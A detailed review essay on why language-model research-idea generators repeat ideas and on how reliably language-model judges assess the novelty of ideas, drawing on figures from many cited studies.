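The score for 50 proposals ranges from 1 if they are identical to 50 if they are completely unrelated. Five doctoral students who compared sets of proposals agreed with the score 87% of the time. However, the score can be much lower than the number of distinct ideas. Fifty proposals on one topic that all had different methods would score only about 3.5 if their similarity to each other was 0.8.

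The agents' roles made a large difference when Chen, Tong and colleagues pooled the proposals from all topics:

| Roles in the group | Vendi score |
|---|---|
| First-year doctoral students of equal rank | 8.08 |
| A senior leader and two collaborators | 6.93 |
| Researchers of mixed seniority | 6.08 |
| No distinct roles | 5.57 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 |

Chen, Tong and colleagues blame the leader's authority, and their transcripts show how it could work. In about 61% of discussions with a leader, collaborators opened with phrases such as "Building on", and they openly disagreed in fewer than 1%. In one discussion, the leader assigned neuroimaging as the subject, both collaborators kept to it, and the title of the final proposal recombined the leader's suggestions. If the leader is the same model each time, it will tend to suggest similar directions, and collaborators who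 rarely disagree will not move the group away from them.

The scores support this only in part. Groups with a leader ranked second in the pooled results, above groups without distinct roles. But when the researchers scored each topic separately, which matters more to someone who wants many ideas on one topic, groups without distinct roles scored higher (3.09, against 2.29 with a leader). The gap persisted at two other temperatures, which is good evidence that a leader reduces variety. However, another comparison in the same paper implies a score of 1.66 for groups without distinct roles, and the paper does not explain the discrepancy. Among agents of equal rank, senior researchers scored slightly higher than junior ones, so seniority alone did not reduce variety.

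The results on communication conflict more seriously. The paper concludes that agents should work independently at first, because groups that began by writing without seeing each other's text had the most varied contributions early in the discussion. But among agents with no distinct roles, these groups' final proposals were less varied than those of groups in which everyone could read everything from the start. Writing separately first scored 2.67 and full visibility scored 3.13, with full visibility doing better on all 20 topics. Among agents playing doctoral students, there was no reliable difference. With GPT-5.1, writing separately first scored 2.53, which was higher than the standard discussion format (1.66) but lower than full visibility (2.82). These results do not show that more communication generally reduces variety.

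Adding agents raised the average score slightly, from 3.09 for groups of three to 3.32 for groups of seven, with increases on 17 of 20 topics. The score divided by the number of agents fell from 1.03 to 0.47, which the researchers describe as a steep loss of efficiency. But each group wrote a single proposal whatever its size, so there was no reason to expect the score to grow in proportion to the number of agents.

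A further test supports the idea that copies of one model have too much in common. Chen, Tong and colleagues replaced the three copies with DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. The score for experts from different fields rose from 2.20 to 2.94, although the mixed groups covered only five topics. The score for doctoral students of equal rank fell slightly in that small test but rose from 2.76 to 3.40 in a larger test with all 20 topics.

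The paper also cites post-training as a cause, because GPT-5.1's proposals scored 46% lower than DeepSeek-V3's, supposedly with the same roles. But the DeepSeek figure used there matches the one for groups without distinct roles. The gap is about 24% with the figure the paper gives elsewhere for experts from different fields. The two models also differ in many ways besides post-training.

All these comparisons are between different kinds of group, so they do not establish that discussion makes ideas less varied than a single model's. Tang and Yang's results for methods more elaborate than a single prompt are mixed, so they do not settle the question either.

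### The same pattern in product ideas

Language models also repeat ideas outside research, as would be expected if the causes lie in how the models work. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, which found GPT-4's product ideas less varied than those students wrote before ChatGPT existed, also analysed data from three earlier studies on business ideas for reusing materials, the consequences of imaginary events and unusual uses for objects. Model ideas were less varied in every comparison. Literature searches and the format of research proposals therefore cannot be the main cause.

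Consumers rated GPT-4's product ideas slightly less novel than the students' (about 36% against 41% on a scale from 0 to 100%), whereas the model-generated ideas in the Stanford study received high novelty ratings. Consumers also said they were more likely to buy GPT-4's products, which made up 35 of the 40 with the highest purchase ratings. Models can therefore repeat ideas whether or not their ideas are rated more novel than people's.

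These ratings suggest that models may also return to some ideas because those ideas are good. The further a student's idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the less likely consumers were to say they would buy the product. Training that favours useful answers could steer a model away from unusual but unpromising ideas. The link between distance and purchase intent is only a correlation, though, and an idea's quality cannot explain why a model would suggest it many times.

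In the product study, most of the later models produced more varied ideas than the original GPT-4, whose ideas had an average distance of 0.585 from one another. This also casts doubt on the view that models become more repetitive with each generation. Results were inconsistent for models that reason before answering. The average distance was 0.752 for DeepSeek R1 but only 0.495 for OpenAI's o3-mini, which kept suggesting desk organisers.

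## Can a judge that scores ideas one at a time notice repetition?

A judge that scores ideas one at a time cannot notice repetition, however accurate it is, because it doesn't see the other ideas. A generator that repeats the same few ideas therefore loses no points for it, and can even score higher if those ideas rate well. A judge that sees the whole set may do better. Language models detect repetition fairly well in sets of maths solutions and short texts, but a search found no similar test on research ideas.

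### Why copies never lower an average

Let J(x) be the score a judge gives idea x when it sees only that idea. Many evaluations summarise a set of n ideas by the average:

average = (J(x₁) + J(x₂) + … + J(xₙ)) ÷ n

Suppose someone removes idea a from the set and puts in a copy of idea b, which scored at least as high. The average changes by:

(J(b) − J(a)) ÷ n

This is never negative, so the swap never lowers the average. Repeating the swap until only copies of the best idea remain gives the highest average possible with those ideas. The argument assumes that a copy scores the same as the original, but the scores need not be accurate.

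For example, one set might contain ten different ideas that score 6 each, and another might contain ten rewordings of one idea that score 7 each. The rewordings have the higher average, but if each distinct idea counts once, they total only 7, while the different ideas total 60.

Counting this way treats a copy as worthless, which is a little harsh, since a rewording may fix a detail or explain the method better. *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse* makes the milder assumption that an idea loses value when many others are similar. Even so, each of the nine extra copies would have to be worth more than 84% of the original for the rewordings to have the higher total (7 + 9 × 0.84 × 7 ≈ 60).

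A median, a percentile or the share of ideas above some mark does not help, because none of these can fall when one score rises and the others stay the same. Ranking ideas against a published paper has the same problem. One novelty score in *AgentPanel* (2026) depends on how often generated ideas rank above the idea in a target paper. If three of ten ideas rank above the paper's idea, replacing the other seven with copies of those three would produce a perfect score.

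A judge could predict which ideas language models produce often and give them lower scores. Models seem to have some ability to make this prediction. *Anchorless Diversification for Parallel LLM Ideation* (Ibrahim, Azad and Baten, 2026) found that stories, slogans and uses for objects became more varied when the prompt asked for a response that would stand out from others. But a judge with this ability would still give a high score to each of ten copies of an unusual idea.

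Average quality and variety also conflicted in experiments by Chen, Tong and colleagues. Groups of agents playing experts from different fields wrote proposals with a higher average quality score than groups playing early-career researchers of equal rank (8.50 against 7.88 out of 10). But the expert groups had the lowest Vendi score of the five kinds of group, and the early-career groups had the highest. Anyone who chose between these two by average quality would have picked the more repetitive one.

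### Tournaments and shortlists

A pairwise judge only picks the better of two ideas, so a copy tends to win and lose against the same opponents as the original. Under Elo, the expected result of a match depends only on the difference between the two ratings, so all the copies of a strong idea move towards the same high rating. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that automate research, points out that a tournament only adds up the judge's preferences, so it cannot supply information the judge lacks.

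A Swiss-system tournament pairs ideas with similar scores, so copies of the same idea end up being compared with each other, but this lowers their ranking only a little. For example, a five-round tournament might have 32 proposals, four of them copies of the best idea, and a judge that always picks the better proposal. If the pairings keep the copies apart for as long as possible, one copy finishes with five wins and the other three with four. Only two other proposals reach four wins, so a shortlist of six contains just three distinct ideas.

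Repeats are most harmful when a developer keeps only the top few ideas from a large set. The Stanford generator produced 4,000 raw ideas per topic, of which about 200 were distinct, so each idea appeared in 20 versions on average. If a judge had scored all 4,000 and given every version of an idea the same score, a shortlist of ten could have been ten versions of one idea.

Real judges are less consistent, which makes the shortlist more varied but gives repeated ideas another advantage. Suppose each score contains a random error with a standard deviation of one point. The highest score among 20 versions of an idea that deserves a 6 will then be about 7.9 on average, compared with 7 for an idea that deserves a 7 and appears only once. Deleting duplicates after scoring would preserve this advantage if the highest-scoring version of each idea were kept. Si and colleagues avoided most of this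 advantage by deleting near-duplicates before their tournament.

### Human reviewers have the same limitation

Experts who rate single proposals cannot see repetition across the whole set either. In the Stanford study, each reviewer rated two to seven ideas, 3.8 on average, at least one of which came from a person. Software had also removed near-duplicates beforehand.

Few reviewers would have seen a repeat even without that step. If a generator has 200 equally likely ideas on a topic, six random picks include a repeat only about 7% of the time. The reviewers could therefore judge the novelty of every idea correctly without learning anything about how repetitive the generator was.

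### What a judge would have to see

One solution is to show the judge several ideas in the same prompt and ask how much they differ. The prompt has to define what counts as a difference. In *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026), a judge compares two sets of answers to the same problem, and its prompt excludes differences in wording, formatting and variable names. Under the rubric in *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which concerns marketing, paraphrases count as a single idea.

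A judge can't carefully compare thousands of proposals in one prompt, so it may need a memory of earlier ideas instead. *MuseScorer* (2025) uses one to score the rarity of uses that people suggest for everyday objects. The software gives a language model each new idea with a limited number of stored ones, and the model returns the number of the stored idea that the new one rephrases, or −1 if none matches. This takes one request per idea rather than one per pair. However, the model misses a repeat if the software doesn't retrieve the matching idea, and the prompt limits matches to "very obviously" rephrased versions, so slightly altered ideas count as new.

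The third option is to leave the judge unchanged and have software calculate a separate measure for the set. The result depends on which ideas are in the set. Wang and colleagues measured diversity both within groups of five ideas, which a model had written from the same papers, and across all 50 ideas for a topic. A generator could write five quite different ideas per request but repeat nearly the same five every time, and only the larger set would reveal this.

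### Marginal novelty: what one more idea adds

Marginal novelty is how much an idea adds to those already chosen. A simple version uses the closest match:

marginal novelty of x = 1 − similarity between x and the closest idea already chosen

Suppose a developer has chosen idea A and must pick one more. Idea B scores 7 from the judge but has a similarity of 0.9 to A, while idea C scores 6 and has a similarity of 0.4. Their marginal novelty, which is 1 minus the similarity, is 0.1 for B and 0.6 for C. If the developer multiplies marginal novelty by the judge's score, B gets 0.7 and C gets 3.6, so C ranks higher despite its lower individual score.

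The Stanford duplicate filter also uses marginal novelty, counting an idea as distinct only if it scores at least 0.2 against all earlier ideas. Ibrahim and colleagues used a related method, farthest-first selection, to choose three representative ideas from a set. This method starts with the most central idea and repeatedly adds the one farthest from those already chosen.

Farthest-first selection ignores quality, so it can pick an irrelevant or garbled proposal because it is far from all the others. A developer therefore has to combine distance with a quality score, and there is no obviously correct way to weigh the two.

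The result can also depend on the order of the ideas. Suppose a rule keeps an idea only if its similarity to every idea already kept is below 0.8. If B has a similarity of 0.85 to both A and C, and A and C have a similarity of 0.70, the rule keeps A and C when it starts with A, but only B when it starts with B.

In an additional check on their fitness products, Deng and colleagues avoided this by linking every pair of ideas above a similarity threshold and counting each connected group as one concept. The order of the ideas then no longer matters, but A, B and C count as one concept even though A and C are fairly different. By this count, 47.8% of GPT-4o's 990 ideas were unique concepts, compared with 98.8% for people.

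### The Vendi score: how varied the whole set is

The Vendi score, the effective number of distinct items in a set, does not depend on order. Friedman and Dieng (2022) introduced it in *The Vendi Score*. These are its values for some sets of ten ideas:

| Set of ten ideas | Vendi score |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 1.0 |
| Ten rewordings, each pair with similarity 0.95 | 1.3 |
| Nine copies and one unrelated idea | 1.4 |
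| Five unrelated ideas, each appearing twice | 5.0 |
| Ten different ideas on one topic, each pair with similarity 0.5 | 5.3 |
| Ten completely unrelated ideas | 10.0 |

The score easily separates the ten rewordings from the ten different ideas, whereas the average ranked the rewordings higher. But the score also depends on how evenly the set is spread across distinct ideas, so it doesn't simply count them. For example, a set with nine copies of one idea and one unrelated idea scores only 1.4, although it contains two distinct ideas.

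Friedman and Dieng note that the user must choose the similarity function and that the score should be used alongside a measure of quality. Ten unrelated pieces of nonsense would score 10. The score also cannot exceed the number of items, which makes sets of different sizes hard to compare. *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?* (2024) examines how the score behaves as the sample grows and proposes a truncated version with better guarantees.

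*Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 diversity measures on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. The sets were built to differ in the number of topics, how evenly the sentences covered them, or how far apart the topics were. A good measure should rank the sets in order of diversity. The average rank correlation with the correct order was 0.77 for the Vendi score and 0.88 for graph entropy, the best measure. A perfect score is 1.

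Su and colleagues recommend against using the average distance between pairs, which did worse than several alternatives. Wang and colleagues and several other studies of research ideas use this measure. To measure the number of topics, Su and colleagues recommend measures such as the average distance from each item to its nearest neighbour. However, that measure can't distinguish ten copies of one idea from five ideas that each appear twice, since it gives both sets a score of 0.

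These results come from single sentences, and some depended on which embedding network was used, so the ranking of measures may differ for research proposals. They are still a good reason not to rely on a single diversity score.

### What published systems and benchmarks do

Some systems, including the Stanford generator and Google's Co-Scientist, remove repeats before or during judging. Chen and Zhang report the share of unique ideas alongside a quality score, which is the share of ideas with a tournament score above 4. Copies of a strong idea could raise the quality score, but they would also lower the share of unique ideas.

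Other systems check only for overlap with earlier papers. Ding and colleagues describe one, SciMON, which revises an idea until it differs enough from related papers. SciMON could still give the same new idea to many users. Of the 24 working systems that Ding and colleagues examined, only nine reported any method for checking novelty. They also say that few of the idea generators they discuss measure variety across all accepted proposals.

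Many evaluations report novelty only for single ideas or as an average. In *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026), a judge rates the novelty of ideas from four systems on a scale from 1 to 5, and each system's score is the mean of 300 judgments (three for each of 100 starting points). Repetition would not lower this score, even if a system proposed much the same method for all 100 starting points.

Tests of the judges also tend to use single ideas or pairs. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) gives the judge one idea and its related papers, and *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (2026) covers pointwise and pairwise judging. These tests are reasonable for measuring accuracy on single ideas, but a judge could pass either one and still miss repetition in a set.

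A few benchmarks, including *IdeaTaste*, score whole sets of ideas. Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced another, LiveIdeaBench, in *Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context*. It prompts a model to generate ideas from a single scientific keyword. Judges score each idea alone for originality, feasibility and clarity. A judge also compares the ideas for the same keyword and grades their "fluency" from D for identical ideas to A for completely different ideas about different problems.

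In *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) used an adapted version of this benchmark to test five generators on 40 keywords. Three judges compared every pair among five ideas. The researchers ran each generator on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and on the Chinese model GLM-5.2. Their own generator, CAR, builds ideas from a network of concepts in published papers.

| Generator | Originality, GPT-5.4 | Fluency, GPT-5.4 | Originality, GLM-5.2 | Fluency, GLM-5.2 |
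|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 6.38 | 6.15 | 5.60 | 7.94 |
| The AI Scientist | 4.69 | 6.19 | 5.66 | 6.88 |
| The AI Scientist-v2 | 6.13 | 7.11 | 6.29 | 7.54 |
| Stanford generator | 7.16 | 7.97 | 6.45 | 8.67 |
| CAR | 6.75 | 8.28 | 6.89 | 8.80 |

In this table, originality does not predict fluency well. With GPT-5.4, the single prompt scored 1.69 points higher than The AI Scientist on originality, but their fluency was almost identical. With GLM-5.2, the two had nearly the same originality, but the single prompt's ideas differed more from each other.

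The fluency scores have limits too. Yu and colleagues checked their originality scores against the Stanford reviews, but those reviews rated ideas one at a time, so they can't be used to check the fluency scores. Five ideas are also too few to reveal the kind of repetition in the Stanford count. A generator with only 200 equally likely ideas would look almost perfect, because only about 5% of its sets of five would contain a repeat.

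Combining scores can hide repetition again. LiveIdeaBench averages fluency with the three other scores as part of its overall assessment, so a two-point drop in fluency lowers that average by only half a point. The survey *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (2025) recommends evaluating novelty and diversity together because ideas can be unique and still concentrate in one area. Reporting separate scores for novelty and diversity would make such cases easier to see.

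### Tests of judges on whole sets

The most relevant tests of whether a model judge can tell a repetitive set from a varied one come from other fields. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) may be the closest to research ideas, because two solutions to a maths problem, like two research ideas, can use the same approach in different words. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 received a set of correct solutions to a problem and sorted them by approach. It agreed with the human labels 85% of the time, while the human annotators agreed with each other 80% of the time. In the 64 cases where all the annotators agreed, the model disagreed with them twice. The usual diversity measures did not reliably detect differences in approach.

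This is good evidence that a recent model can recognise a repeated method when it is shown the alternatives and told to look for repeats. Maths solutions are easier to sort than research proposals, though, because every step is written out. Proposals are often vague about how a method works, so the judge would have to guess whether two descriptions mean the same thing.

Model judges also agree fairly well with people about the diversity of simpler texts. In *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025), GPT-4o rated the diversity of two sets of everyday sentences and agreed with people's preferences 80.6% of the time. The people agreed with each other only moderately (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.45, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect).

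*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) compared sets of four responses from a model trained for diversity with sets from a baseline model. On 16 of the 18 prompts with published scores, both the judge and the people found the diversity-trained model's responses more varied. They agreed much less on how large the difference was for each prompt. The correlation between their scores across those prompts is only about 0.4, although the paper calls the scores highly correlated.

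An older test suggests that judges can reward repetition when they aren't told to look for it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list, and added the rewording to the original answer. An answer with five points then had ten, but no new information. The judges scored identical answers as ties, but sometimes rated the padded answers above the originals.

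The padded answers were also longer, so the result may reflect a preference for length as much as a failure to detect repetition. The judges were also models from 2023. A similar experiment on research ideas would need sets of equal length that contain one to ten distinct ideas, with the same average score for individual ideas in every set. Researchers could then ask one group of judges how novel each set is and another how many different ideas it contains. If only the second group detected the repetition, changing the instructions might be enough to fix the problem.

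## How reliably do language models judge the novelty of a single idea?

Language models do not judge the novelty of a single research idea reliably. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (October 2026), removing a sentence about reviewers from the prompt changed one judge's verdict on more than half of the pairs of ideas it compared. Models are much more accurate on narrower questions, such as whether a particular paper already contains an idea. Their accuracy on novelty is hard to measure because the correct answers come from human experts, who often disagree.

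### From conference papers to ideas

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which judged ideas for the Stanford generator, correctly identified the accepted paper in 71.4% of pairs of accepted and rejected ICLR 2024 papers. But Si and colleagues found that it did little better than chance on the ideas in their own study.

The test measured whether five judges could distinguish the quarter of those ideas with the highest average review scores from the quarter with the lowest. The best judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet comparing ideas in pairs, agreed with the reviewers 53.3% of the time. GPT-4o agreed 50.0% of the time when it scored ideas directly and 45.0% when it compared pairs, and the rate for the reviewer component of The AI Scientist was 43.3%. Human reviewers agreed with one another 56.1% of the time.

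These figures are too imprecise to rank the judges. All their scores are multiples of one sixtieth, so the test probably contained 60 ideas. A score of 53.3% would then mean 32 correct answers, compared with 30 expected from guessing. The margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the test cannot distinguish the best judge from random guessing or from a human reviewer. The test also measured agreement on average review scores, not on novelty alone.

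Several things could explain why success on papers did not carry over to ideas. One is that reviewers agree less about ideas, which limits how well any judge can do. Suppose each half of an idea's reviewers independently places it in the right group with probability q. The halves agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

Agreement of 56.1% on ideas implies that a perfect judge would match the verdict of half of the reviewers about 67% of the time. For the ICLR papers, where agreement was 71.9%, it would do so about 83% of the time. A perfect judge would have scored somewhat above 67% in the Stanford test, because the labels came from all of an idea's reviewers. Noisy labels therefore probably explain only part of the drop.

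The material also differed, because the project proposals that Si and colleagues had adapted from the papers described methods that somebody had already carried out. Claude 3.5 Sonnet may also have memorized some of the papers, since ICLR published its 2024 decisions months before the model's release.

Newer judges seem to do better on this kind of idea. Yu and colleagues had a panel of models search for related papers and then rate the novelty of 98 proposals that experts had already rated. The rank correlation with the experts' ratings was about 0.39, and 0.41 after averaging three runs. That is almost exactly their estimate for agreement among experts, but the margin of error for the difference between the two correlations runs from −0.30 to +0.25, and they had used the same proposals to choose the judge's settings. In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*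 (2026), a judge's novelty scores differed from experts' scores by 1.70 points, compared with 1.73 between experts. This comparison slightly favours the judge because the researchers compared its scores with a combined expert score instead of each expert's. The Stanford team also put its review scores online in 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training.

### Six judges and a set of extreme cases

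Noy Sternlicht and colleagues ran the most thorough test of novelty judges so far in *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*. To find ideas whose novelty was fairly clear, they used reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions. A language model extracted the passages in which reviewers called a contribution original or unoriginal. A doctoral student checked 50 of these passages and agreed with the model on 47.

An idea counted as novel if most reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and the conference accepted the paper with a rating in the top tenth of its research area. An idea counted as less novel if most reviewers disputed its originality, none praised it, and the conference rejected the paper with a rating in the bottom tenth. These criteria produced 154 novel ideas and 145 less novel ones. Judges saw only abstracts, without results.

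Developers mostly use judges on generated ideas, so Sternlicht and colleagues also built a set that mixes generated and human ideas. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a novel idea, giving it only the name of a research area and no access to papers. They paired each of the 154 generated ideas with one of the novel human ideas from the same area and assumed that the human idea was more novel.

The judges were three models from Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4). None could have learned the reviewers' verdicts in training, because the reviews appeared after it. In the pointwise test, each model classified an idea as novel or not three times, and the majority answer counted. In the pairwise test, each model compared each pair of ideas six times, three in each order, because models tend to favour an idea for its position. A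 tie counted as a wrong answer.

The standard prompt defines novelty and warns against crediting trivial combinations. With this prompt, the judges picked the right human idea in 74.0 to 83.8% of pairs, a modest result for ideas from opposite ends of the conference's ratings. On the mixed pairs, their accuracy ranged from 39.6% for Sonnet 4.5 to 86.4% for Opus 4.6.

The pointwise results use F1, a measure that combines two kinds of accuracy. Precision is the share of the ideas a judge calls novel that really are, and recall is the share of the novel ideas that it finds:

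F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "novel" and "not novel", here on a scale from 0 to 100. Guessing would score about 50. The judges scored from 61 to 81 on the human ideas and from about 65 to 89 on the mixed set.

### A sentence about reviewers

The largest effect came from a very small change in the pairwise prompt. One version stated that reviewers at a top AI conference had judged one idea novel and the other not, and asked the judge to identify the one they had judged novel. Another version left out the reviewers and asked which idea was novel. These are GPT-5.4's results on the 154 mixed pairs:

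| Prompt | Correct pairs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Which idea did reviewers judge novel? | 144 | 93.5% |
| Standard prompt with criteria | 120 | 77.9% |
| Which idea is novel? | 63 | 40.9% |

The top and bottom rows differ by 81 pairs, or 52.6 percentage points, so the judge must have answered the two prompts differently on at least that many pairs. Its answers differed on slightly more, 55.8% of all pairs, because some verdicts also changed in the other direction. Ties explain little of the drop, since the judge declared a tie on fewer than 10% of pairs under either prompt.

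Sternlicht and colleagues did not establish why the sentence matters. A mention of conference reviewers may lead the judge to choose the idea that resembles a real submission, which in the mixed pairs was always the idea labelled novel. The results for human pairs fit this explanation, because both ideas were real submissions and GPT-5.4's accuracy differed by only about 7 points between the two prompts. Writing style alone cannot explain the effect, because GPT-5.4's accuracy on the mixed pairs differed even more between the prompts (90.3% and 22.1%) when the researchers rewrote every idea as a short plan with a purpose and a mechanism.

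Opus 4.6, the strongest judge on the mixed pairs, was less stable than GPT-5.4 on human papers. Its accuracy on them differed by 21 points between the same two prompts, mainly because it declared ties on 35.7% of pairs without the reviewers and 11.0% with them. A developer who tested both judges on human papers would therefore have considered GPT-5.4 the safer choice, although GPT-5.4's verdicts on generated ideas depended most on the prompt.

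The best prompt also varied by judge. In the pointwise test on human ideas, removing the warnings about trivial combinations raised GPT-5.4's macro-F1 from 67 to 77 and lowered Opus 4.6's from 81 to 74, which reversed their ranking.

This instability affects comparisons between idea generators, a common use of novelty judges. Sternlicht and colleagues had the judges compare ideas by Opus 4.5 with ideas by the weaker Sonnet 4.5. When Sonnet 4.5 was the judge, it chose Opus 4.5's idea in 38.3% of pairs with the standard prompt and in 66.9% with the prompt about reviewers (ties counted as losses for Opus 4.5). The choice of prompt could therefore change which generator a paper reports as more original. The OpenAI judges' figures changed by at most 7.1 points.

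### Searching, thinking longer and using special software

Giving the judges five relevant abstracts per idea made only some of them more accurate. The largest statistically significant gain was 16 points. To see why the abstracts did not always help, Sternlicht and colleagues read ten cases in which GPT-5.4 was consistently right without them and consistently wrong with them.

In some cases, the judge matched each part of an idea to a different paper and dismissed the combination that reviewers had praised. In others, the abstracts made a weak idea look original. One generated proposal was to learn representations of taste and smell from their links with images, text, audio and molecular structure. Without the abstracts, GPT-5.4 dismissed it as a broad mixture of known components. When given the abstracts, it noted that no single paper covered the whole proposal and called it novel. The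 prompt may have encouraged this because it defined novelty relative to the supplied papers.

Longer reasoning did not reliably help either. Switching from high to low reasoning effort lowered scores by at most 7 points and usually made little difference. In the pointwise test on human ideas, GPT-5.4's score rose from 67 to 73 at low effort.

Five abstracts may be too few, so the researchers also built a judge on the newer GPT-5.6 Sol that could search for papers without a limit on searches. It reached a macro-F1 of 78 on the mixed set, 11 points lower than Opus 4.6 with the five abstracts, and cost about ten times as much.

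Two specialised novelty checkers did worse than a plain prompt. The Idea Novelty Checker collects papers, filters and ranks them, and compares the idea with the top ten. The AI Scientist's checker searches for up to ten rounds before it decides. All the results in this table use Opus 4.6:

| Judge | Macro-F1, human ideas | Macro-F1, mixed set | Cost of judging the human ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, low reasoning effort | 74 | 85 | $2 |
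| Plain prompt, high reasoning effort | 81 | 89 | $14 |
| High effort and five abstracts | 80 | 89 | $25 |
| Idea Novelty Checker | 56 | 64 | $30 |
| The AI Scientist's checker | 65 | 77 | $78 |

The first three judges answered three times per idea and the two checkers once, but this does not explain the gap, because a single answer to the plain prompt at high effort still scored 78 and 90. The result counts less against the checkers because their developers designed them to find overlapping papers, while these labels reflect reviewers' judgments of a paper's overall originality.

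### Scores that stay in the middle

A judge that rates novelty on a scale can also fail by avoiding the ends of the scale. Schopf and Färber found this in *Is this Idea Novel?*, which introduced RINoBench, a benchmark of 1,381 ideas from ICLR 2022 and 2023 submissions. Each idea has a list of related papers and a score from 1 (not novel) to 5 (highly novel) based on the reviewers' ratings. Seven models received each idea, the titles and abstracts of its related papers, and a description of each score.

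Most of the seven models' answers were 3 or 4. None of the models correctly identified any idea with a score of 1, and the best model, GPT-5, had a macro-F1 of 17.2 over the five scores.

That is worse than random guessing. If someone assigned scores at random, using each score as often as the reviewers did, their precision and recall for a score given to a share p of the ideas would both be about p, and so would F1. The five shares add up to 100%, so the average F1 would be about 20%. GPT-5 was off by 0.93 points on average, while giving every idea in the test set a 3 would have been off by only 0.86.

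The scores could still contain some information despite the results on both measures, since a judge could put ideas in roughly the right order while giving nearly all of them a 3 or a 4. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (Zyskind, 2026) tested this with six models from late 2026, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The models graded RINoBench ideas that reviewers had scored 4 or 5 above ideas that reviewers had scored 1 or 2 about 68% of the time, with ties counting as half. So the models can rank ideas by novelty somewhat, even if their scores are poorly calibrated.

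The models' reasons seemed much better than their scores, but the measure used for the reasons is generous. GPT-5's justifications covered about 90% of the reviewers' arguments about what was already known and 86% of those about what was new. Coverage is the number of the model's arguments that the reviewers' justification supports, divided by the number of arguments in that justification and capped at 100%. A model that makes one of a reviewer's two points twice, in different words, therefore gets 100%. The models also gave many more arguments than the reviewers, which made matches more likely.

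A model's written assessment of an idea can agree with the reviewers' even when its score is higher. For example, reviewers gave a 1 to an idea for learning Green's functions (a tool for solving differential equations) with neural networks, because others had already done it. Claude Opus 4.5 similarly wrote that the core components were well established, but gave the idea a 3.

### Reading the verdict inside the model

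That last example comes from a test of six newer commercial models in *Think-Probe-Respond* (Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa, 2026). These models also favoured middling scores. The researchers suspected that a model forms a more accurate judgement while it reasons, then gives a safer score when it answers. Their method tries to extract the judgement before the model answers.

The model first reasons about the idea with only verbal descriptions of the five levels, so that it doesn't settle on a number early. When the reasoning ends, software copies the model's hidden state, a long list of numbers in the network's last layer from which the model would calculate its next word. A small classifier then converts this list, h, into a probability for each novelty level k:

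probability of level k ∝ e^(wₖ · h + bₖ)

Training on 1,104 ideas with reviewers' scores sets the weights wₖ and bₖ but does not change the language model. Finally, the software adds the description of the most likely level to the text, and the model writes a justification for that level.

With nine open-weight models, this method scored between 20.0 and 25.2 on macro-F1. On average, it beat the best alternative for the same model by a relative 22.3%, equivalent to going from 18 to 22, or from slightly below random guessing to slightly above it. Most of the models began to identify some ideas with a score of 1 or 5. But the test set has only 277 ideas, 15 of which have a score of 1, so a few lucky answers could noticeably change the result. Schopf and colleagues also used results from the same test set to justify reading the hidden state at the end of the reasoning, and this may have inflated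 the gain.

Even if the gain is real, it may not come from a hidden judgement. The classifier learned from more than a thousand examples how ICLR reviewers use the scale, and that alone could correct a tendency to choose middle scores. Access to hidden states does not appear to be necessary, since Zyskind reached a macro-F1 of 24.3 without it by averaging several models' written ratings and using reviewer-scored examples to learn how to convert the average into a final score. But labelled examples do not automatically solve the problem. Schopf and colleagues also fine-tuned the language models on them, and this helped less than their own method did.

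### Narrower questions

Models do much better when they only have to recognise an overlap with a given paper. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?*, tested this without relying on reviewers' opinions. They had a model disguise 95 recent conference papers as 380 new proposals. Each novelty check had access to up to 20 papers, and should have rejected the proposal when these included the original and accepted it when the original was removed. The checks should also have accepted a separate set of 400 generated ideas, each with at least one contribution that researchers later published.

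| Check | Disguised papers rejected (of 380) | Rejected without the original (of 380) | Later-published ideas rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford generator's | 380 | 359 | 96.0% |
| The AI Scientist's | 380 | 91 | 51.8% |
| CoI-Agent's | 368 | 31 | 3.8% |
| ClaimNov | 367 | 18 | 1.5% |

In the audit, the Stanford check caught every copy because it rejected nearly every proposal. The same check had removed only about 1% of proposals in the original Stanford study. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the audit used a newer model and supplied papers very close to each proposal, but they show how much a check's strictness depends on the setting and that models are not always reluctant to call an idea unoriginal.

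Liu and colleagues' own system, ClaimNov, splits a proposal into claims and compares each with claims in earlier papers. A model then reads the whole list and decides whether the proposal is novel. When the model read the closest abstracts instead, it rejected 11.8% of the later-published ideas, compared with 1.5% when it read the list. So the form in which a judge sees earlier work may matter more than whether it sees any.

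An important limit of the test is that the right paper was always among the few that the check could read. In Gupta and Pruthi's study of plagiarism, finding the right paper was the hard part. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also both wrote the disguises and judged them, which may have made the copies easier to recognise.

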